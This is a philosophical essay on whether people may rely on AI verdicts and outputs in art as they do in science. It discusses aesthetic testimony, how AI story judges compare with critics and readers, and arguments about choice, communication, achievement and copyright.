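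Philosophers who reject aesthetic testimony can still accept using recommendations to choose a film. Some regard a recommendation as a prediction about what someone will enjoy, which is a claim about the viewer rather than the film's beauty. This fits a streaming service's recommendations fairly well. Hopkins allows the norm against relying on aesthetic testimony to lapse when someone has to choose a film and has nothing else to go on, but holds that only her own judgement counts once she has seen it.

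In *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*, Nguyen (2017) argues that neither account covers everything people do with testimony. He imagines a parent who has listened to a lot of rap and hears nothing worthwhile in it. The parent's child wants rap lessons, and a friend who teaches music theory tells the parent that rap is complicated and musically valuable. The parent believes the friend and pays for the lessons. He already knew the child would enjoy them, so he isn't using the friend's verdict to predict that. He also lets the verdict override his own experience of rap, much as preemption recommends.

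Acting on testimony isn't always acceptable, though. In another of Nguyen's examples, a rich man buys a Turner because experts assure him it is beautiful. He studies it for a long time, sees no beauty in it, and gives up hope of seeing any, but still hangs it in his bedroom for the rest of his life. This seems ridiculous, but a museum could reasonably display the same painting on the experts' word. Nguyen suggests that people accept testimony that a work merits being found beautiful, but not testimony that it is beautiful.

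This distinction is subtle, but it fits how people might use an AI judge. A museum could use a well-tested AI to help choose which of 10,000 submissions its curators should look at, and a parent could ask one which kinds of music are worth studying. Neither would have to claim to see the beauty in anything. They would need better evidence about the AI than a filmgoer does, because a mistake could lead the museum to overlook a good painter or the parent to choose years of the wrong music lessons.

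According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nguyen later argued that the point of engaging with art is mostly to form judgements, not to end up with correct ones. He compares a person who adopts someone else's verdict to a marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish line. But a verdict can also encourage engagement. Someone who reads that a difficult album is brilliant may listen to it five more times to find out why.

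### Agreement with critics

The evidence needed to call an AI judge accurate depends on the standard it is supposed to meet. One standard is the opinion of critics or other experts, who often disagree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of their disagreement. When experts passed or failed stories on various tests, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for theme but only about 0.40 for originality and 0.27 for coherence. If half the stories pass, a kappa of 0.40 means two experts agree on 70% of them. An AI that agreed with one expert 70% of the time would then predict her verdicts as well as another expert could.

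In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025), leading language models did little better than chance on a test of judging which writing was better. A model trained on experts' edits did better, matching experts' preferences 66% of the time overall and 72.2% of the time when it scored one text clearly above the other. Such a model could help sort drafts, but its verdict is weak evidence that any particular draft is good.

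Averaging many experts' judgments would make the standard less dependent on one person's quirks, but it would also hide real disagreement. If half the experts love a novel and half hate it, an AI that calls it mediocre matches the average but agrees with none of them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of story evaluation, notes that a judge's reliability depends on "a consensus that does not always exist".

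### Agreement with audiences

Audiences provide far more data. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories that people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. In each pair, one story received clearly more votes even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them. The researchers also balanced the pairs by length, because longer stories tended to win.

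The best ordinary language model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more popular story 73% of the time. Small open models scored 56% to 60%, and models trained on votes for earlier stories reached 78%. A magazine that wanted stories these voters would like could use such a model to narrow down a large pile of submissions.

A popular story isn't necessarily a good one. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline. A model trained on these votes may learn to undervalue quiet stories. Fein and colleagues think that language models lack the emotions behind human judgements of writing but can learn from people's combined preferences. If so, such a model's verdict is an estimate of what has pleased other people. Kant rejected that kind of evidence, but it is still good evidence for someone choosing what to read.

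Small changes in the test can alter the results. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared texts after removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, while reward models that wrote out their reasoning first did so 81.8% of the time. Fein and colleagues, however, found that reasoning lowered the accuracy of one type of trained judge from 78% to 72%.

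### A bias toward AI writing

An AI judge can also be biased toward writing by other AI systems. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories by people with 100 by five recent models. About 115 people and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Neither the people nor Llama was told who wrote each story. The table shows the average ratings for four of the qualities.

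| Quality | People rating human stories | People rating AI stories | Llama rating human stories | Llama rating AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Human ratings showed a statistically significant difference on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the AI stories. Llama rated the AI stories higher on all 11, although it hadn't written any of those stories. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so those scores couldn't help anyone choose between them.

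Llama's ratings of the human stories also agreed poorly with readers' ratings. The rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. If no stories had tied, 0.23 would mean that Llama and the readers put about 61% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing.

The human ratings are a rough standard because each story received only about two. Most participants were native Italian speakers, and some may have read the human stories in an AI translation that smoothed over differences in style. Llama 3.3 is also an old model, and a stronger one might judge better. Still, a publisher that used such a judge to choose among human and AI submissions could reject human writers whose stories its readers would have liked just as much.

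Agreement among several AI judges doesn't necessarily mean they are right about what readers value. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five newer models rated 950 creative responses and agreed moderately well, at 0.586 for quality and 0.654 for novelty on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they could have agreed because they all learned to like the same features of AI prose.

### The test of time

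David Hume thought that the surest evidence of a work's value is that people still admire it after governments, religions and fashions have changed. In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson builds on this to argue that if critics in many periods have judged a work excellent, people can know that it is excellent even if they haven't experienced it. For example, someone who has never heard any Beethoven can know that his music is good. Since almost all the evidence that such works are good is what critics have said, Robson concludes that aesthetic testimony can be legitimate.

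He thinks that long agreement is often more reliable than a first-hand judgement. In a major music competition, the randomly assigned playing order affected how well the musicians did. Such things may influence one juror, but they can't explain why people have admired *Oedipus* for more than 2,000 years. Order can affect AI judges too, so Fein and colleagues showed them each pair of stories in both orders. This is an advantage of software, because human jurors can't forget the performances they have heard and judge them afresh in reverse order.

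Long agreement among critics is good evidence only if later critics didn't copy earlier ones. Robson thinks they were independent enough, since critics often overturn reputations. Hume thought Joseph Addison was obviously better than John Bunyan, but most modern critics disagree. An AI that matched Hume's verdicts perfectly would have made the same mistake.

A language model is much less independent. If it calls *Oedipus* a masterpiece, it may be repeating the critics in its training data, so its verdict adds little to theirs. A fairer test would use recent works without established reputations. But Robson's examples of lasting agreement cover well over a century, so checking the model's verdicts this way could take too long to help someone choosing a novel this year.

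Researchers could instead train a model only on texts written before 1850, ask it to rank the novels of that year, and see whether it picked the ones people still admire. Even this would test only half of its judgement because, as Robson points out, good works can disappear for reasons unrelated to their quality, including prejudice against an artist's sex, race or class. If the model praised a forgotten novel, it might have made a mistake, or it might have found a book that critics should have remembered.

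### When the AI gives reasons

The philosophical debate is mostly about verdicts given without reasons, but critics usually explain theirs. Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, had GPT-4o write art criticism using a framework by the philosopher Noël Carroll, in which description and interpretation support a final evaluation. At a science event, they showed 60 visitors two critiques of each of five paintings, one by GPT-4o and one by a human. Four of the human critiques came from experts at Smarthistory, an art education site.

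Visitors identified the human critique 51.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. One of the five comparisons used a famous joke about Goya's portrait of the Spanish royal family, "A picture of the corner grocer who has just won the lottery", and most visitors thought an AI had written it. Without that comparison, they were right 56.3% of the time.

The test favored the AI. The researchers replaced any AI critique that contained an obvious factual error. They also had GPT-4o shorten the Smarthistory critiques and remove facts that a viewer couldn't infer from the painting, such as historical background, so the edited critiques lost much of the experts' knowledge. The result shows that AI criticism can pass for human criticism under these conditions, but nobody tested whether the AI's evaluations were right.

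AI criticism can still be useful to someone looking at a painting. If it points out that everyone in the painted crowd is ignoring the woman in the middle, the viewer can look and decide whether this makes the picture more moving. The viewer is then judging from their own experience, as Wollheim and Hopkins require. The AI has only told them where to look, and it doesn't need proven good taste for that. But the viewer can't check a claim about the painter's life by looking at the painting, so they would need a reliable source for it.

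## Does the case for relying on AI in science carry over to art?

An AI that points out a detail in a painting still leaves the viewer to judge the picture, which may be why she went to the museum. People who make art also have to decide which parts of the work to do themselves. Suppose a novelist's readers like an AI's stories better than hers, and she has good reason to think the AI's stories contain nothing copied. By her readers' standard she isn't good enough, and the AI's output is trustworthy. Whether she should let it write her next book then depends on step 3 of the common argument, that the task's only purpose is a good output. A chemist who needs a protein's shape can usually accept that step without thinking about it.

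### What audiences want

One argument for granting step 3 in art as well starts from the audience.

1. People make art for an audience.
2. The audience wants a good work, for example one that is moving, beautiful or funny.
3. Who or what made a work doesn't change how good it is.
4. So a good output is all that making art is for.

In April 2023 an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. The media researcher Melissa Avdeeff, in a set of short essays on AI art written with Benn and colleagues, notes that listeners often called it better than Drake's own songs. She asks why listeners should care how a song they enjoy was made. Critics also attacked drum machines, synthesizers and autotune as inauthentic before these became normal.

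The song is weaker evidence than it seems, because listeners were mostly enjoying something a person had made. Ghostwriter produced the beats, and the software worked from an original vocal recording.

Audiences also sometimes care who made a work, not just how good it is. In the same set of essays, the ethicist Claire Benn predicts that Taylor Swift's fans would desert her if they discovered that someone else had written her lyrics, even though the songs would sound the same. This is a guess, and many singers have devoted fans even though other people wrote their songs. But *Struggle Premium* (2026) describes a persistent preference for human-made art over AI art of comparable quality. Someone who wants music at the right speed for a run probably doesn't care who made it, so the case for relying on AI works for her. It doesn't work for a fan who wants to know what Swift herself has to say.

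### Assistants and tools

A different argument is that artists have long left parts of their work to assistants and machines, and the results were still art and still theirs. If AI is one more helper of this kind, artists may rely on it too.

*The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* uses the *Mona Lisa* as an example. Francesco del Giocondo commissioned the portrait of his wife, and people of his class expected an idealised likeness. Leonardo da Vinci decided how to achieve this, for instance by choosing twilight for her sittings. His apprentices may have done much of the painting.

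The paper divides the traditional artistic process into vision, planning and execution. Someone who types a short request into an image generator supplies some of the vision, little of the planning and none of the execution. Their role is closer to that of Francesco, who commissioned the *Mona Lisa*, than to that of Leonardo, who is credited with painting it. But other people spend a lot of time refining their prompts and reworking the results. The three stages also weren't fully separate for Leonardo, whose idea of the portrait changed over the years he worked on it.

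*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) offers a better way to separate these cases. Human authorship depends less on how many steps a person performs than on whether her reasons shape the work as it develops. She has to be able to form new reasons along the way, reflect on them, change the work because of them, and reject the system's default direction. A program may have a record that she has often liked blue, but no information about whether she has a reason to use it in this picture.

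Suppose two people each generate 50 pictures with an AI program. One picks the prettiest. The other realises from the pictures that her original idea was sentimental, changes it, and pushes the program towards something it wouldn't have offered on its own. Cao's conditions favour the second person, although Cao doesn't think meeting them is enough to make someone the author.

This supports some uses of AI, but not step 3. An artist who has AI paint the background so she can concentrate on the faces evidently wants to do part of the work herself.

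### Making what one otherwise couldn't

AI also helps people who would not have made anything without it.

1. Many people have ideas for pictures, songs or films but lack the skill or money to make them.
2. AI lets them do so.
3. They give up no creative activity, because they would otherwise have made nothing.
4. So they have something to gain by relying on AI and nothing to lose.

Cao accepts that people who can't draw can now produce complex images, and that people who have never made a film can produce short dramas. The worry is that producing more doesn't make someone better at forming and carrying out creative ideas. She may also lose the ability to produce this work if she loses access to the platform. But a person who could never compose is no worse off when her subscription ends than she was before it began.

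The third premise is the weak one, because some people would have made something without AI. In another of the essays by Avdeeff and colleagues, the philosopher Lindsay Brainard imagines a student called Sage who loves drawing and has worked hard to improve. When Sage sees how quickly AI can produce pictures in her favourite style, she drops her plan to become an illustrator and studies accounting. She stops drawing even as a hobby, watches TikTok videos instead, and is perfectly happy.

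Brainard finds this sad and thinks Sage is mistaken to believe that the only point of drawing is to produce good pictures, which is step 3 applied to drawing. The story doesn't prove that Sage is mistaken, since people often abandon hobbies without regret. But she could have learned to make whatever AI let her make, so the argument about people who would otherwise make nothing doesn't apply to her.

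### Does art consist of choices?

*Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (2024), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, may be the best-known argument against relying on AI in art.

1. Art results from making many choices, both large and small.
2. Someone who prompts an AI makes few choices, and the program fills in the rest by averaging or imitating what other people have done.
3. So prompting an AI, as people ordinarily do it, doesn't produce interesting art, and the person can't claim credit for the result.

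By Chiang's rough count, a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, while a 100-word prompt takes about 100. The program has to supply the other 99%. He thinks these small choices matter as much as the plot. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another that meant the same thing.

Chiang allows exceptions. Photographers have a great many choices to make, though people once thought they just pointed a camera. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with the program DALL-E 2 to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Chiang accepts that someone who works with such fine control could deserve to be called an artist. He doubts that companies will build tools for people like Miller, because they are selling the ability to make images with little effort.

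In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, Wong (2024) replies that artists can make fewer choices without producing lesser art. A famous collage from the early 1900s was made by pasting strips of paper where they fell. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at printing stones, and Vera Molnar used simple algorithms to place lines and colours. The French art establishment once ridiculed Manet and Monet, whose paintings were less realistic than academic ones and seemed to take less effort.

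These examples are counterexamples to any rule that requires a minimum number of choices. They give less support to someone who types "a knight fights a dragon" and keeps the first picture. An artist who drops paper to see what happens when she gives up control has a purpose that shapes the work. The person who typed the prompt may simply want a picture quickly. Exhibiting that picture to make people notice what the program does with a lazy request could be closer to what the collage artist did.

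Part of Chiang's case is that AI fiction is terrible, which he blamed on averaging. Better models can overcome that objection, and in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers already preferred the fine-tuned model's passages slightly more often than the human ones. But the choices a better model makes still aren't the user's. This matters to a novelist who wants to decide how each sentence sounds, but not to a shopkeeper who needs a leaflet.

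Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that following rules can be creative only if it involves agency, and that generative AI only models some of what agents do. This is a reason to doubt that an AI program could be an artist. Even if that is correct, a reader can enjoy a story without believing that its source was creative.

### Meaning what one says

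Chiang also argues from what art is for.

1. A work of art is an act of communication between the artist and an audience.
2. Communication requires an intention to communicate, which AI lacks.
3. So even an excellent AI output can't do what a work of art is for.

Chiang compares art to an apology. "I'm sorry" is unoriginal, but it means something if the speaker is sincere. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran an advertisement in which a father used its Gemini chatbot to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete, then withdrew it after viewers complained. Chiang points out that nobody expects such a letter to be well written. It matters to the girl and the athlete because it is heartfelt.

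Brainard says something similar about pictures. Every time she looks at the work of a friend who is a tattoo artist, she understands that friend a little better. A picture from an image generator shows what the program can do and what its developers trained it on, but the viewer can't get to know anyone through it.

The obvious reply is that a person can mean words she didn't write. People sign printed birthday cards sincerely. West African griots, whom audiences celebrate for their creativity, largely see their work as preserving rather than inventing. A girl could read a chatbot's draft, find that it expresses exactly what she feels about the athlete, and send it. The intention would then be hers, and it wouldn't matter that the chatbot has none.

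Chiang notes that people don't copy the verse from a card in their own handwriting, because that would feel dishonest. The girl could avoid dishonesty by saying that a chatbot had helped. The athlete would still learn that the girl admired her, but not what the girl would have chosen to say. A better chatbot might write a better letter, but it would not reduce that loss. The communication argument is therefore a good objection to step 3 whenever the recipient wants to hear from a particular person, but a poor one to using AI for the music in a car advertisement, since few viewers hope to learn about the composer.

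### Is difficulty worth anything?

Some philosophers value the work itself, whether or not it communicates anything. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory of achievement from her book. She doesn't discuss AI, but her theory leads to an argument against step 3.

1. An achievement is a difficult process that a person performs competently and that ends in a product.
2. Achievements are valuable partly because they are difficult.
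3. If an AI does the difficult part, the person achieves less.
4. So a person can lose something by relying on AI even if the output is just as good.

Bradford thinks being at the top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, but climbing it is a great achievement, and reaching the summit by helicopter isn't. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most adults. Competence matters too, since someone who works hard without knowing what she is doing doesn't achieve anything if she happens to succeed.

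Calling difficulty good seems odd, since people spend so much of their lives avoiding it. Bradford explains its value through perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle, on which a good life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. She counts the will among them, and difficult tasks exercise the will. Bradford had argued earlier, in *The Value of Achievements* (2012), that the worth of a product such as a cure for cancer can't account for all the worth of achieving it.

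Bradford argues that this doesn't mean people should wash their clothes by hand, because they usually have more valuable achievements to pursue, such as a career or a family. She also points out that people choose difficulty in their free time, such as when they bake bread or brew beer that they could easily buy better.

*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that this theory concentrates too much on the will and gets some central achievements wrong. It proposes that an achievement can exercise any of a range of human capacities. Suppose a songwriter thinks of her best melody in ten minutes. It is hard to see how this could be much of an achievement on Bradford's theory, but it could be one on the broader theory if it fully exercised her musical imagination. AI might then make composing easier without making her achievement much smaller, provided it handled the notation and she still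 wrote the melody.

An AI might have achievements of its own. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that, on Bradford's theory, the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had the essential features of an achievement. But an AI's achievement wouldn't give the songwriter back what she lost, just as a chess player doesn't win a game by watching a computer win it.

Bradford's theory gives art no special protection, because a difficult experiment is as much an achievement as a difficult novel. She also accepts that obligations to others often outweigh the value of achievement. A researcher who could find a cure in one year with AI, or in ten without it, shouldn't make patients wait nine more years so that she can achieve more. Usually nobody is waiting for an amateur's painting. People may be more willing to rely on AI in science partly because someone else often needs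 the result.

### Looking for the answer without needing it

Nguyen does draw a contrast between science and art appreciation. His essay *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, on why people should form their own views of art, distinguishes the goal of an activity from its purpose. He and his spouse try hard to win when they play board games, but they avoid strategy guides because their games would become dull if one of them got much better than the other. Winning is the goal, and an exciting game is the purpose. Similarly, a mystery reader tries to work out who did it but would spoil her fun by looking it up.

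His argument, applied to AI, is this.

1. People who appreciate art try to judge it correctly, but mainly for the sake of looking, interpreting and thinking again.
2. People who use science mainly want correct judgements.
3. An AI's verdict supplies a judgement but skips the looking and thinking.
4. So a reliable AI can give people what they mainly want from science, but not what they mainly want from art.

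Nguyen's example of what can be lost is Brandon, who goes round every museum with an audio guide. He looks at each detail it mentions and nothing else, and accepts its opinion only when he can see what it means. The objection to aesthetic testimony doesn't apply to him, because he has seen the paintings for himself, but he has never decided where to look. An AI guide that answered every question could lead many more people to view art this way, though it could also prompt people to look further.

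Stacie Friend, responding to Nguyen in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, agrees that appreciation is the purpose but denies that people have to pursue one thing for the sake of another, as they do in games. If she is right, an AI's verdict would still be no substitute for appreciation, because receiving a verdict isn't appreciating the work. *Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* makes a more damaging objection, that Nguyen misconstrues the value of aesthetic belief. If having a true opinion of a painting is also worthwhile, a reliable AI's verdict gives a person something of value, though not appreciation.

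Nguyen writes about audiences, and his argument extends only to some artists. Kurt Vonnegut told his students to write a poem and then destroy it, and using a chatbot would have defeated the whole purpose. A novelist with a contract presumably wants a finished book as well as the experience of writing it.

Nguyen's contrast also leaves room for deference in some work on art. An art historian tracing how a style spread from city to city wants correct facts, and Nguyen thinks she should sometimes defer to other people's judgements of the paintings. Scientists can't always defer, either. Nguyen cites the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, who argues that experts should judge for themselves within their own field, because a consensus is a useful guide only if they reached it independently. If every protein scientist just adopted AlphaFold's predictions, their agreement would give no further reason to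 believe those predictions.

### Two ways to solve a mathematical problem

Mathematicians can also care how they get a result. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (Duede, 2025) distinguishes creative products from creative approaches. Its example is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A person can notice that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on each make 101, and that there are 50 such pairs, so the sum is 5,050. A computer can get the same answer without any such idea about the problem, by adding the numbers one at a time.

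Duede is most interested in what he calls disciplinary creativity, the creative use of a field's expertise to solve a problem that its experts value. He compares two cases in which mathematicians used computers.

The first is the proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of a finite set of arrangements. Their computer then checked that none of these could occur in a smallest possible map that needed more than four colours, so no such map exists. The computer mechanically carried out part of a mathematical plan, and people could in principle have done the checking by hand. Duede concludes that the computer extended the mathematicians' creativity.

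The second case concerns cap sets. A cap set is made up of strings of equal length that use only the digits 0, 1 and 2. No three different strings in the set may have digits that add up to a multiple of three in every position. For strings of two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would spoil it, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to three in both positions. There are 6,561 strings of eight digits, and the largest known cap set among them had 496 members.

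In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues found one with 512. They had a language model write short programs that ranked the strings, and a second program used each ranking to build a set, then checked and measured it. They gave the best programs back to the model as examples to improve on, and repeated this about a million times. The model had extra training in computer code but not in mathematics. Only the program that checked the sets contained anything specific to the problem, so the researchers could use the same method on quite different problems by changing that program.

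Duede thinks this approach may well be creative, but as engineering rather than as mathematics. It bypassed the expertise of people who study cap sets. He calls this a displacement of disciplinary creativity, and suggests it could let people solve far more problems while perhaps making scientific work less valuable.

It does seem to take mathematical knowledge to see that a problem suits this method and to write the checking program, but that is much less than Appel and Haken contributed. It is harder to say what mathematicians lost. The new cap set has 512 members no matter how it was found, so if Duede is right that something of value is at risk, mathematicians must want more than the result.

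Some of them agree. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, says, as the medallists' statement did, that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. He compares mathematical ideas to children, who need years to grow, and he thinks about his own ideas without AI.

People can understand a result without having discovered it, so scientists who want understanding can still hand some of the work to AI. Heidari and Mohseni's proposed test for when they may do so requires that scientists as a community keep the ability and skills to explain and challenge the results, and that accountable people still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

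The test allows a good deal of reliance on AI. Once trials had shown that a drug found by an AI worked, doctors could use it without fully understanding it, as they use lithium. Scientists would record the finding as verified but not yet understood. The test's requirement for scientists is close to Cao's requirement for artists, who must be able to reject a program's suggestions for reasons of their own.

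### When only the picture matters

Art is sometimes made only for a practical result. Suppose a publisher needs a drawing for a guide to wild plants, so that readers won't mistake foxglove, which is poisonous, for comfrey. A botanist can check whether the leaves are right, and the publisher can test whether readers can use the drawing to tell the plants apart. If an AI drawing passes both tests, it gives the publisher everything it needed from the drawing.

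Chiang concedes something similar about writing. Some text just needs to exist, such as text that attracts views for advertisers or satisfies a bureaucratic requirement, and he doesn't blame people for using AI to produce it. But he worries that demand for such text will grow as it gets easier to write.

For an illustrator, the same commission could be how she earns her living and gets better at drawing, as it might have been for Sage. The publisher can accept step 3 and she can reject it without either being confused, because they want different things from the drawing. Wong adds that calling work routine doesn't settle whether it is reasonable for the person who does it to lose her job.

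A commission can also yield more than the client asked for. Francesco del Giocondo wanted a flattering portrait of his wife from Leonardo, but another competent painter could have given him that.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the common argument to two tasks from science and mathematics and two from creative work.

| Task | Are people not good enough? | Is there good reason to trust the output? | What is the task for? |
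|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a protein's structure | Too slow for millions of proteins, though able to measure one | Yes, for compact proteins with high confidence scores | Usually a shape to use in further work |
| Proving a famous conjecture, where nobody has read the proof | Nobody had proved it without AI | Yes, several proof checkers accept it | Knowing that it is true, and understanding why |
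| Writing an advertising jingle | Usually good enough, but slower and more expensive | Partly: a company can test sales and search for copying | Selling something |
| Writing an elegy for a parent | The question hardly applies | Facts are easy to check, but only the writer knows whether it says what she means | Mourning, and saying something about the parent oneself |

The four tasks have two kinds of purpose, and each kind includes one task from science and one from art. A biologist with a good structure usually has what they wanted, as does a company with a good jingle. The proof and the elegy both leave something undone. A mathematician who has only the proof checker's verdict still doesn't know why the theorem is true, and a daughter who reads out an AI's elegy may feel that she hasn't yet said goodbye.

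Someone else can explain the proof to the mathematician, and an AI could help with that, but nobody can do the daughter's mourning for her by writing the elegy. It also makes little sense to say she isn't good enough to write it, since a more skilful poem by a stranger wouldn't be a better version of what she had to say.

These entries describe typical purposes, and particular people can have others. A student learning to measure protein structures needs the practice even if AlphaFold already has the answer. A school band might write a jingle for fun. A son who can't find words the night before a funeral might tell a chatbot what he remembers about his father, reject whatever doesn't sound like him, and read out what is left. People at funerals often rely on someone else's words by reading a published poem. He would probably contribute more to the elegy with the chatbot than by choosing such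 a poem.

### Who gets the credit

Rules about credit mostly determine who is rewarded, not whether anyone should rely on an output. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) reports that an American appeals court ruled in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that prompts alone aren't enough, though a person can have copyright in the way she selects, arranges or alters AI material. Jason Allen, who used more than 600 prompts to make one picture, is challenging the office in court, and *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) describes the case as still pending in late November. The outcome won't change how the picture looks, just as a checked proof is equally certain whether or not mathematicians reserve the credit for humans. But credit can affect reliance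 indirectly. If a company wants to stop rivals from using its jingle, it can't rely on one made by AI alone, however catchy it is. This is less of a problem for a film studio, because a film as a whole stays protected even if it includes AI-generated effects, as The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* explains. In mathematics, readers still have some reason to care who signed a proof if no computer has checked it.
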